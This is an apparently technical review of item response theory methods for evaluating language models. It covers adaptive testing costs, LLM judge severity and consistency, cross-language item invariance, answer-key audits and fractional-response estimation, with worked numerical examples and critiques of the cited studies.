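Testing four new models on all the items cost $58.31 in total across the nine tests, and adaptive testing cost $0.86. The $58.31 includes the cost of the same BioLaySumm summaries three times, once for each metric, and of the TruthfulQA and FLORES outputs twice. Generating each output once would cost about $31, so adaptive testing still saves about 97%.

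These figures leave out calibration. Seventeen models at four temperatures amount to 68 full evaluations. Each later adaptive test saves about 98% of a full evaluation, so the method breaks even after

68 / 0.98 ≈ 69 evaluations

The paper's estimate is about 70. For BioLaySumm, calibration cost $227, a full evaluation of one model costs $3.46, and an adaptive test costs about 5 cents.

Balkır and colleagues argue that even a single research group can reach 70 evaluations while developing one model, because it tests many settings and intermediate versions. A popular public leaderboard would easily pass that number. They also note that a smaller calibration set would lower the threshold. Calibrating at only one temperature would cut it to about 17 evaluations, probably with little loss, since the other temperatures add few independent respondents.

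Instead of running a full evaluation, a team could test each model on 200 random BioLaySumm articles, which is 15% of the dataset. An adaptive test of about 20 articles would save only 13% of a full evaluation per model over this approach, so the team would need to run more than 500 adaptive tests before the savings matched the work of calibration. The method makes most sense when the calibration scores already exist, as they do for public leaderboards that publish every model's result on every item.

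For a new benchmark without such scores, one option is to decide adaptively when to stop testing, but not which items to present. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a free software package from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. The package presents items in random order and stops when the 97% credible interval for the average score is narrower than 0.05, or when more data no longer narrow it much. It accepts continuous scores and does not need item difficulties.

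Pilditch tested the package on writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, planning 10 attempts at each of 200 items. With continuous scores, the package would have stopped after 54 to 142 of the 2,000 planned attempts. The resulting averages differed from the full results by a mean of 0.011 and at most 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the saving came from planning 10 attempts per item, since a single attempt at each would have cut the work by 90%. The package estimates one model's score and does not rank several, so an error of 0.02 could still put two close models in the wrong order. But it needs no calibration, and 54 to 142 outputs is only about three to seven times as many as the adaptive ranker used per model.

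## Item response models of the judges who score summaries

Balkır and colleagues treated an LLM judge's rating as another continuous score. But a rating depends on the rater as well as the text. Raters differ in severity, and some rarely use the ends of the scale. If different judges rate two summarizers, the summarizer with the more lenient judge has an unearned advantage.

Some item response models separate the quality of a text from the habits of its raters. In these models, each text replaces a respondent in the response matrix, and each rater, or each version of a judge's prompt, replaces an item. θ is therefore the quality of one text, and the models below have no parameter for the language model that wrote it. To compare summarizers, an analyst has to average θ over each one's summaries, and the comparison is fair only if they all summarized the same articles.

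### One threshold for each grade

The grades on a five-point scale are in order but not necessarily evenly spaced. A summary may have to improve much more to move from 4 to 5 than from 2 to 3. The graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969, therefore gives each grade k above the lowest its own threshold bₖ:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The model uses the two-parameter curve once for each threshold. A five-point scale has four thresholds, because every text gets at least a 1. The chance of exactly a 3 is the chance of at least a 3 minus the chance of at least a 4.

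Suppose a judge has a = 1.5 and thresholds of −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and a summary has quality θ = 0.5. The probabilities that the judge gives the summary at least a 2, 3, 4 and 5 are then 0.98, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The judge gives it exactly a 3 with probability 0.40, a 4 with probability 0.40 and a 5 with probability 0.10.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the formula by assuming that the judge forms an impression of the text, equal to its quality plus random noise, and gives the highest grade whose threshold the impression reaches. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the curve above gives the chance of reaching each threshold. A large *a* means little noise.

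### Four versions of the same prompt

Choi and colleagues used the graded response model to test whether a judge measures the same thing when its prompt changes slightly. Their items are four versions of one judging prompt: the original, one with a few misspelled words, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for a few verbs and adjectives. Each version has its own a and thresholds, but all four share one θ for each text. If typos make the judge stricter, that version's thresholds rise, and if typos make the judge less sensitive to quality, its a falls.

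The seven judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama 4 models. They rated news summaries from SummEval, the dataset that Zouhar, Cui and Sachan used for item selection. They also rated chatbot replies from TopicalChat, answers to users' questions from HelpSteer-2, and generated or edited images.

Choi and colleagues computed two statistics for each judge and criterion. For prompt consistency, they take all the texts that received the same grade under one version of the prompt, compute the variance of θ among them, and average this over the grades. The statistic C_V is the standard deviation of that average across the four versions, divided by its mean. The second statistic is the reliability of the quality estimates:

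reliability = variance of estimates / (variance of estimates + average squared standard error)

A judge passes if C_V is at most 0.10 and reliability is at least 0.70. These are the results on SummEval:

| Dimension | Judges with acceptable C_V | Judges with acceptable reliability | Judges with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Consistency | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
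| Fluency | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Coherence | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

No judge passed on all four dimensions. On SummEval, four of the seven judges had reliability below 0.70 on consistency (whether the facts in the summary match the article), with a low of 0.55, although Choi and colleagues describe reliability as high for every criterion. On TopicalChat, reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53 for the yes-or-no question of whether a reply was understandable. Perhaps nearly all the replies were understandable, which would leave little variation to measure.

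Some of the instability may come from the prompts. The SummEval prompt printed in the paper gives the judge a scale of 1 to 3, then a scale of 1 to 5. For three of its criteria, the TopicalChat prompt gives 1 to 5 first, then 1 to 3. Choi and colleagues found that longer definitions of the TopicalChat criteria generally lowered C_V, and that a five-point scale raised reliability on those three criteria from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. The five-point scale may have helped because more grades can carry more information, but it may also have removed the contradiction in the prompt.

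C_V also doesn't detect inconsistency that shifts every grade equally. Suppose the original prompt produces grades from 2 to 5, and a paraphrase makes the judge give every summary exactly one point less. Summaries that shared a grade still do, so the variances stay the same and C_V is zero. An analyst would have to compare the thresholds to notice the change.

In Choi and colleagues' model, θ is the quality of a text as one judge sees it, though they call it genuine quality. If a judge always favors long summaries, it will probably do so under all four versions of the prompt, and the preference will raise θ for long summaries. The image ratings show that reliable ratings can differ from human ones. Their reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. On the text tasks, the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5.

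Choi and colleagues also compared judges with people by measuring the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of θ, which is how far the values in one would have to move on average to match the other. This distance does not depend on which text each value belongs to, so if the distribution is symmetric, a judge that ranked every summary in the reverse of the human order could have a distance of zero. The distance also cannot reliably show that a judge is stricter than people, which is one of the uses they suggest, because each fit centers θ near zero. The ordinary correlations are therefore better evidence of agreement.

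### A separate number for severity

The many-facet Rasch model covers a whole panel of raters and gives each one a severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use a version for summaries that raters score on several dimensions:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − s − d − t_c

The left side is the log-odds of grade c + 1 rather than grade c. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, s is the severity of the rater, and d is the severity of the dimension, which is high if good grades are rare on it. t_c is the threshold for the step from c to c + 1. Unlike the graded response model, this model compares only neighboring grades, and all raters have the same discrimination.

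Suppose a summary has quality θ = 1.2, the dimension has severity d = 0.2, and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a strict rater with s = 0.5, θ − s − d is 0.5. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 0.5 + 1.5, or 2. The log-odds for the next three pairs of adjacent grades are 1, 0 and −1. The lowest grade has a weight of 1, and multiplying by exp(2), exp(1), exp(0) and exp(−1) in turn gives the other four weights, 7.4, 20.1, 20.1 and 7.4. Dividing each of the five weights by their sum gives the probabilities in the first row. The second row is for a lenient rater with s = −0.5.

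| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 13% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 3.46 |
| Lenient | 0.1% | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 4.22 |

The two raters will often disagree by a point, as the model predicts. When one rater scores two summaries on the same dimension, the rater's severity cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the difference in quality.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, a 2020 paper on ratings of online comments, concludes that raters don't have to agree, but each must be consistent for the severity number to describe how that rater scores. Agreement can even mislead, since raters who share a bias agree well. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the same model to human ratings of AI output. They separate quality from severity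 and from centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale.

### How much language models differ in severity

Judges can differ greatly in how leniently they score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 judges' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, because subtracting a constant from every score does not change a correlation.

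Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while those of 11 language models covered 15% to 33% of it. The range of 11 averages will naturally be wider than the gap between two, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the human one.

A severity estimate can also go out of date when the judge is updated. On the Brazilian essays, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. If one judge rates every summarizer, its severity affects them all equally and should not change their order much. But a leaderboard that keeps old scores and uses a new version of the judge for later entries could show a change in quality that is due only to the new judge.

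An evaluator can estimate the offset from texts that people have already scored. In Sunkavalli's tests, a correction based on 100 such essays reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human scores about individual essays. For one strict judge and a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of all essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

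Judges do not always differ greatly in severity. *Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 conference paper on scoring an English test, found that a language model's overall severity was similar to a human expert's. This match between one model and one expert does not rule out large differences among other judges.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine language models on a severity scale calibrated with human ratings of hateful comments. All nine were less severe than the median human, which here means that they more readily gave high hatefulness ratings. Reversing the order of the ten questions in the prompt made four of the models significantly more severe, dividing their odds of choosing the next higher grade by 1.3 to 1.8.

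### What severity leaves unexplained

Cong and colleagues asked whether people and LLM judges find the same summaries hard to rate. The fitted many-facet model gives each rating an expected value, and the residual is the actual rating minus that value. Residual hardness is the average absolute residual over all raters of one summary on one dimension.

In the example above, suppose the strict rater gives a 3 and the lenient one a 4. The residuals are −0.46 and −0.22, so residual hardness is 0.34. Severity explains most of the one-point difference between the raters. If they give a 2 and a 5 instead, the residuals are −1.46 and 0.78, and residual hardness rises to 1.12.

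Cong and colleagues used 1,600 SummEval summaries from 16 systems. One panel had eight human raters, three experts and five crowdworkers, and the other had 17 open-weight language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Both panels rated every summary from 1 to 5 on all four dimensions, which gives 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension.

The researchers fitted the model to each panel separately. Comparing the fits can show whether the panels agree on quality and residual hardness, but not whether the language models were stricter than the people, because each fit sets its panel's average severity to zero.

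The two sets of quality estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.37. For residual hardness, the correlation was 0.145 across the 6,400 combinations. Cong and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the smaller language models, and finally without the crowdworkers. These are the rank correlations:

| Panels | Quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All people, all 17 language models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
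| All people, the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Three experts, the same seven models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Better panels agree much more about quality, but hardly more about which ratings are hard to predict (last row). Cong and colleagues conclude that a judge can match people on quality without finding the same cases difficult.

Part of the contrast probably comes from noise. Each quality estimate uses 32 human ratings and 68 from language models, but the hardness estimate for one summary on one dimension uses only 8 and 17, and only three human ratings if the humans are limited to experts. If only 30% of the variation in human hardness and 50% of that in the language models' hardness were repeatable, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.37 × √(0.3 × 0.5), or 0.14. The Pearson correlation did rise, from 0.145 to 0.28, when Cong and colleagues averaged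 hardness over the four dimensions.

A split-half test, which correlates hardness computed separately from each half of a panel, would help to settle this. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a different kind of model, in which the respondent is the LLM grader, the item is a student's answer, and θ is the grader's ability to assign the correct label. Difficulties estimated from two halves of 17 graders correlated at 0.79. The paper reports no such figure for residual hardness.

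Cong and colleagues also compared the four dimensions. They call a case hard if its residual hardness is above the median for that panel.

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Because of the median cutoff, about half of all cases are hard for each panel by definition, and a high rate on one dimension forces lower rates on the others. The 74.7% therefore means that consistency was hard for the language models relative to the other dimensions. It doesn't show that consistency was harder for them than for people, though checking facts against the article may well be a particular problem for language models, as the paper suggests.

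Residual hardness can reflect disagreement among raters or a pattern that the item response model leaves out. It does not measure low quality, and Cong and colleagues warn against reading it as the inherent difficulty or ambiguity of a case. In the human panel, it was nearly a measure of disagreement, and its rank correlations with weighted agreement were −0.83 to −0.87. In the language-model panel, the correlations were only −0.37 to −0.62, so the same hardness value may mean different things in the two panels.

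The hardness measure also depends on where a summary lies on the scale. With the thresholds from the example, a rater who follows the model exactly has an average absolute residual of 0.80 when θ − s − d is 0.5. When θ − s − d is 3.5, nearly every rating is a 5, and the average falls to 0.23. Some cases therefore look easy only because their ratings can hardly vary. Dividing each residual by its expected standard deviation would largely correct for this, but the hardness measure uses raw residuals. If the two panels use the scale differently, this effect could explain part of the mismatch in hardness.

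Ratings can also be wrong when residual hardness is low. If all 17 language models miss the same invented date and give the summary the high rating that the item response model predicts, the case counts as easy. Cong and colleagues propose sending human reviewers the cases that are easy for people but hard for language models. That could catch some unstable ratings, but not errors that the judges share.

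Finding those cases in advance is also difficult. They make up 23% of the total, close to the 25% expected if hardness in the two panels were unrelated. A classifier that used the words, lengths and other simple features of the article and summary reached an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The panel contained only small models, and stronger judges may struggle with different cases.

### Whether to change the ratings or the model

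Large residuals can mean that the ratings are faulty or that the model is too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol defend the Rasch school's view that the data must fit the model. On this view, misfit is a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the definition of what they are rating, and the analyst should fix that problem instead of adding parameters until the model fits.

Stanford AIMS Lab lists specific objectivity among the grounds for the Rasch model's special status. This property means that a comparison between two texts should not depend on which raters scored them, and a comparison between two raters should not depend on which texts they scored. The second requirement fails when raters differ in discrimination. Suppose two raters have the same threshold of 0 for a grade of at least 4, but one has a = 2 and the other a = 0.5. Their chances of giving that grade are 0.88 and 0.62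 for a text at θ = 1, and 0.12 and 0.38 for a text at θ = −1. The second rater is stricter with good texts and more lenient with bad ones, so no single number describes the difference in severity.

Real judges sometimes behave like this. In Sunkavalli's study, they scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Random error in the human scores exaggerates this pattern, because many essays with very high human scores got them partly by chance. In a check with two independent human raters, the pattern still appeared on two of the four sets of English essays. It was absent on one set and reversed on the other.

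Choi and colleagues, by contrast, reject a Rasch-type model because it assumes equal discrimination, which they consider too restrictive when a judge responds differently to different prompts. Cong and colleagues extend the Rasch model in their study of short answers. Several answers respond to the same question, which can violate local independence, so the researchers add a term for each grader's particular strength or weakness on that question.

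An analyst who chooses a more accommodating model can miss disordered thresholds. Suppose a three-grade question has thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5 in the many-facet model. A 2 is more likely than a 1 only above 0.5, but a 3 is more likely than a 2 above −0.5, so 2 is never the most likely grade. Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds for questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, even though the language models agreed well on most questions. For violence, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.76.

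When a question's thresholds are out of order, Sachdeva and Boudol would merge grades or revise the question. The graded response model cannot reveal this problem, because its thresholds are always in order. Cong and colleagues also force the thresholds into order in their many-facet model, which removes one of the checks that the Rasch school values most. But disordered thresholds don't prove that raters confuse the grades. They can also arise when raters seldom use the middle grades, which may be reasonable for a question about calls for genocide.

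The SummEval study tried both ways of handling misfit. Adding a term for each rater's severity on each dimension raised the Pearson correlation in residual hardness between people and language models from 0.145 to 0.28, so the mismatch between them had probably looked larger under the simpler model than it was. Leaving out raters with poor fit lowered the correlation to 0.11. The correlation was low either way, but it was more than twice as high with the severity terms as with the poorly fitting raters left out.

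To identify those raters, Cong and colleagues used two statistics, infit and outfit. Infit is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the variance the model predicts for them. Its expected value is 1, with higher values meaning erratic ratings and lower values meaning overly predictable ones. They flagged raters outside the usual range of 0.5 to 1.5. The remaining panel fits the model better, but the results no longer describe every judge tested.

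Sunkavalli's infit values were 0.11 to 0.78, so the language models' ratings were much too predictable. The likely cause is halo, in which a general impression of an essay influences all five of its subscores. Sunkavalli kept the Rasch model only as a "descriptive projection" and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. When six of the judges scored each of the five criteria in a separate request, the median remaining correlation among the subscores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports the Rasch school's advice to fix the measurement first, which is easier with language models than with people because an evaluator can change the prompt and have the same judge rate everything again.

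No change of prompt will remove all the misfit between a judge's ratings and the item response model, and an evaluator who has to use a particular judge can't simply discard the ratings that fit poorly. In practice, evaluators add terms to the item response model, whether they want to diagnose the misfit or correct for it. Sachdeva and Boudol added one for each combination of language model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. They use these terms to find questions that language models interpret differently from people. An evaluator who instead kept the terms in the scoring model to correct each rating would have to estimate them again whenever the judge or the prompt changed.

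## Whether item difficulty holds across languages and test conditions

Calibrating an item bank takes many models and much computing, and the work is worthwhile only if the item parameters also suit later models. This invariance makes the bank reusable, and adaptive tests depend on it most. They give each model different items and use the stored difficulties to put the results on one scale, so a wrong difficulty leads to a wrong ability estimate. Critics often question invariance, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes the objection that the values IRT infers depend on the population of respondents.

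The usual test is for differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A difference in scores alone is not DIF. Suppose a model has ability 1 in English and −0.5 in Swahili. Its chance of solving an item of difficulty b = 0 falls from 0.73 to 0.38, although the item is equally difficult in both languages. An item shows DIF if the chance of solving it falls by more or less than the drop in ability explains.

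Because the zero of each calibration is arbitrary, analysts need anchor items, which they assume behave the same way in both groups. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.4 in the English calibration and 0.3 in the Swahili one. Subtracting 0.7 from every Swahili difficulty lines up the two scales. If another item has a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 1.9 in Swahili, its adjusted Swahili difficulty is 1.2, which is 1.0 higher than in English. A respondent at θ = 0.2 then has a 27% chance of solving it in Swahili, compared with 50% in English.

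### The same questions in several languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested invariance on two benchmarks translated from English. The first, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages: Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The second is Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from which they used 400 questions in seven of those languages. About 100 open-weight models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, took each benchmark.

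The researchers fitted a Rasch model separately for each language (and, on Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas) and compared the order of the item difficulties across languages. Their main measure was Kendall's W, which equals 1 when the order is the same in every language. W was 0.54 on MGSM and ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 across the subjects of Global MMLU.

W is easier to interpret after conversion to the average rank correlation between pairs of languages. With m languages and no ties,

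average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The average correlation in item difficulty between languages was 0.50 for MGSM and 0.52 for Global MMLU. On MGSM, German and Russian had the highest correlation, at 0.72, while French and Telugu had a correlation of only 0.19. Dhar and colleagues conclude that difficulty "transfers reliably", which is too strong for an average correlation of 0.5. Some problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, but the ranks of others varied widely.

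The conversion also changes the result of one of the researchers' checks, which tested whether similarities among the European languages might inflate the agreement. Removing all the Indo-European languages raised W slightly on MGSM, from 0.544 to 0.560, and the researchers took this as evidence against inflation. But W tends to be higher when there are fewer languages. The average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM, where five languages remained, and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU, where three remained. The similar languages did raise the average, though a fair amount of agreement remains without them.

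Discrimination in the two-parameter model hardly carried over between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Noise explains only a small part of this, because when Dhar and colleagues split the language models into two halves and fitted each half in the same language, the MGSM discriminations correlated at 0.61. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so poorly in Japanese.

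They also tested whether items chosen in one language preserve the ranking of models in another. They selected the half of the items with the most information for an average model, and compared accuracy on that half with accuracy on the full benchmark in the other language. The table shows median rank correlations for models left out of the calibration.

| Basis for choosing items | MGSM | Global MMLU |
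|---|---|---|
| One-parameter model | 0.949 | 0.877 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.962 | 0.777 |
| Three-parameter model | 0.959 | 0.729 |
| Average accuracy on each item | 0.954 | 0.879 |

The simplest item response model is clearly the safest on Global MMLU, but choosing items by average accuracy works equally well. The high correlations are weak evidence that item difficulties stay the same, because every model answered the same items, and half of a benchmark usually ranks models much as the whole does even if the difficulties of individual items have changed.

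### Which items shift

Dhar and colleagues compared each language with English to find the items responsible. They used as anchors the quarter of the items with the most stable ranks, and tested the rest. On MGSM, an average of 48% of the tested items showed significant DIF, ranging from 34% in the most similar language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. Since the 63 anchors were not tested, the average amounts to about 36% of all 250 problems.

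The average absolute shift in difficulty among the tested MGSM items was 1.14 logits. With about 100 models and information of 0.15 per answer, estimation error alone would produce an average shift of only about 0.3. The true error is somewhat larger because some of the models are related, so the share of items with significant shifts is less certain than the existence of large shifts.

On Global MMLU, 32% of the tested items overall showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). The rate was 69% in Swahili and 21% to 27% in the other five languages.

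The results for science subjects conflict. Dhar and colleagues describe these subjects as more stable across languages because their questions kept a more similar order of difficulty. Yet science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest DIF rate of the six subject areas, 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. The test may detect more DIF in science if more science questions are of middling difficulty, which would give them smaller standard errors. But the shifts in difficulty were also larger on average in science than in the humanities, so the claim that science questions are safer to translate needs more evidence.

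Shifts this large would matter for an adaptive test. Suppose two models take different sets of 20 MGSM problems in another language, and an analyst scores them with the English difficulties. If the shifts are roughly normal and average 1.14 in absolute value, they add a typical error of about 0.4 to the estimated difference between the two models' abilities, and the reported standard errors would not include this error.

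DIF analysis can detect only items whose difficulty shifts relative to the anchors. If translation made every problem one logit harder, the data would look exactly as if every model had become one logit less able. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes because rankings within a language stay the same.

### An audit of faulty items

Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the shifted items. But an item can also be faulty in its original language. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for incorrect answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Some of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. In the others, models had to pick the best of two or more responses.

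Their method uses a four-parameter model, which gives each curve a ceiling d as well as a floor c:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a model's choice matches the key. Land and Bikel held the abilities of 114 models fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. As ability rises, P approaches 1 in the d = 1 fit and falls to zero in the d = 0 fit. They flagged an item if the d = 0 fit was better.

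This flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving aside those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the keyed answer said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

The check on these results was not fully independent of the indicator, which flags items on which strong models reject the key. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after weighing the judgements of several strong models. If strong models shared a misconception, both the check and the indicator could mark a correct key as wrong. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, performed almost as well, with a precision of 91.5% for the top 200 items and 79% for the top 874.

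Running this kind of audit separately in each language could detect translations that make the keyed answer wrong, because strong models would then reject that answer. It would miss translations that only make a question harder, because the probability of a correct answer would still rise with ability.

### Fractional responses need only the right mean

An item's difficulty can change with its language and with how an evaluator records the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator may record whether the model picked the correct option, or the probability the model gave to that option. Takayama and Shimizu put both kinds of record on one scale with a loss function that accepts fractions as well as zeros and ones. The economists Leslie Papke and Jeffrey Wooldridge introduced this method, called fractional-response quasi-likelihood, in 1996 for outcomes such as participation rates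 in pension plans.

As the logit of the expected score P rises, the slope of the loss for one score Y is

P − Y

These slopes average zero at the true parameters if the average score equals P, regardless of the spread or shape of the score distribution. For example, if the expected score is 0.6, the average loss is lowest at P = 0.6 whether 60% of the scores are 1 and 40% are 0, or half are 0.5 and half are 0.7.

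The distribution does affect precision. The variance is 0.24 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, but the usual likelihood formula would assume 0.24 in both. Takayama and Shimizu therefore use a "sandwich" standard error, which takes the spread from the actual residuals. For a single expected score estimated from n independent scores, its value in logits is

√Σ(Y − P)² / [nP(1 − P)]

With 100 scores, this gives 0.20 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

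*Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, takes a different approach to similar data, using Beta-IRT to model both the probabilities that language models assign to answers and their pass rates over repeated attempts. Specifying a full distribution can make more efficient use of the data if that distribution is correct. Quasi-likelihood is then somewhat less efficient, but it requires fewer assumptions.

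Takayama and Shimizu tested their method in simulations with 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 models. The error in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Probabilities gave smaller errors than right-or-wrong answers did. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities worked slightly better than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. The size of this advantage depends on the simulated noise, which they set low for probabilities.

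More data could also make the estimates worse. Adding models with right-or-wrong answers to a starting set of 100 models with probabilities initially increased the item errors. The method weights every observation equally, so noisy answers count as much as precise ones. Similarly, a plain average of 100 scores with variance 0.01 has a standard error of 0.010, but adding 100 scores with variance 0.24 raises it to 0.025. Giving the noisy scores less weight would prevent this.

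### The same models on two leaderboards

The simulations assumed that both kinds of record have the same mean at a given ability. To see what happens with real data, Takayama and Shimizu joined the MMLU records of two leaderboards and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of the 57 subjects. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied probabilities for 6,487 models, and HELM supplied right-or-wrong answers for 79. Only 22 models were in both.

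For the 22 shared models, ability estimates from HELM tended to be higher than those from the Open LLM Leaderboard, even with the same item parameters. Most of the difference is probably because the leaderboard data records the probability a model gives the correct option, while HELM's records whether the model's answer was correct. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average probability of 0.6, but its accuracy is 100% if it always picks the most probable option. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into picks this way, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's.

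The remaining differences varied in size and direction by model and subject, so adding a single correction to every HELM ability would not make the records equivalent. The two leaderboards also used different prompts, and models with matching names may not have been identical.

Pooling the records also reduced precision for the shared models. Their typical standard error was 0.13 with probabilities alone, 0.50 with HELM answers alone and 0.18 with both. Joining the leaderboards is mainly useful for including models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had only right-or-wrong records.

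This analysis shows a shift in ability, but it doesn't test whether difficulty stayed the same across the leaderboards, because the joint fit gives each question only one difficulty. About 99% of the models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so those difficulties mostly reflect its test conditions.

Coding agents raise a similar problem, because each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and prompts. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Most models had run in only one scaffold, but 35 runs overlapped enough to separate the effects of model and scaffold. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. In one scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o had one of its worst, 26%.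 These results show that a test condition can change ability, but they leave open whether some tasks are harder in one scaffold than in another, because the analysis assumes that each task is equally difficult in every scaffold.

### Few models, and many relatives

Invariance and DIF are both hard to test when the item parameters are imprecise. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods under three common item response models. Its simulations covered 18,000 conditions, with items and abilities based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

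Bulut cites earlier work that found 30 respondents too few to recover item parameters well, and follows its advice to simulate data from one's own fitted model. In Bulut's simulations, which had 27 or 54 runs, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This doesn't contradict the warning, because Bulut used a Rasch-type model with no discriminations to estimate, the true difficulties were widely spread, and the simulated data fitted the model by design. With few respondents, an analyst can hope to learn roughly which items are hard, but not how steep each item's curve is.

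Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a neural network to estimate four parameters for each of 41,871 items from the answers of 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so most items must share their pattern with others, and the answers provide no basis for assigning those items different parameters. Zhou and colleagues report that the parameters stayed fairly stable when they refitted the network on subsets of the items, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. But every refit used the same 12 models, and testing invariance requires refitting the same items with different models.

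*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which adding items to a benchmark improved the estimates of model ability but did little for the estimates of item parameters such as difficulty. Adding models improved the item estimates.

Running the same models more times improves the estimate of an item's difficulty only up to a point. Each model has its own strengths and weaknesses on particular items, and repeated runs measure these more precisely but don't average them out. Suppose 50 equally able models take one item, their true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 around the item's response curve, and each run adds variance of 0.24. With 100 runs per model, the standard error of the item's average is 0.022. Raising this to 1,000 runs lowers the error only to 0.021, while doubling the number of models and keeping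 100 runs each lowers it to 0.016.

Related models add less information than independent ones. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, models derived from Mistral tended to form a separate band. Their estimated abilities differed from those of other models with the same average probability on government and politics questions, which suggests that they did relatively well on a different mix of questions. Weighting the questions by discrimination made the bands nearly coincide, but Takayama and Shimizu explain that this follows from how the method computes ability, so it isn't evidence that the families behave alike.

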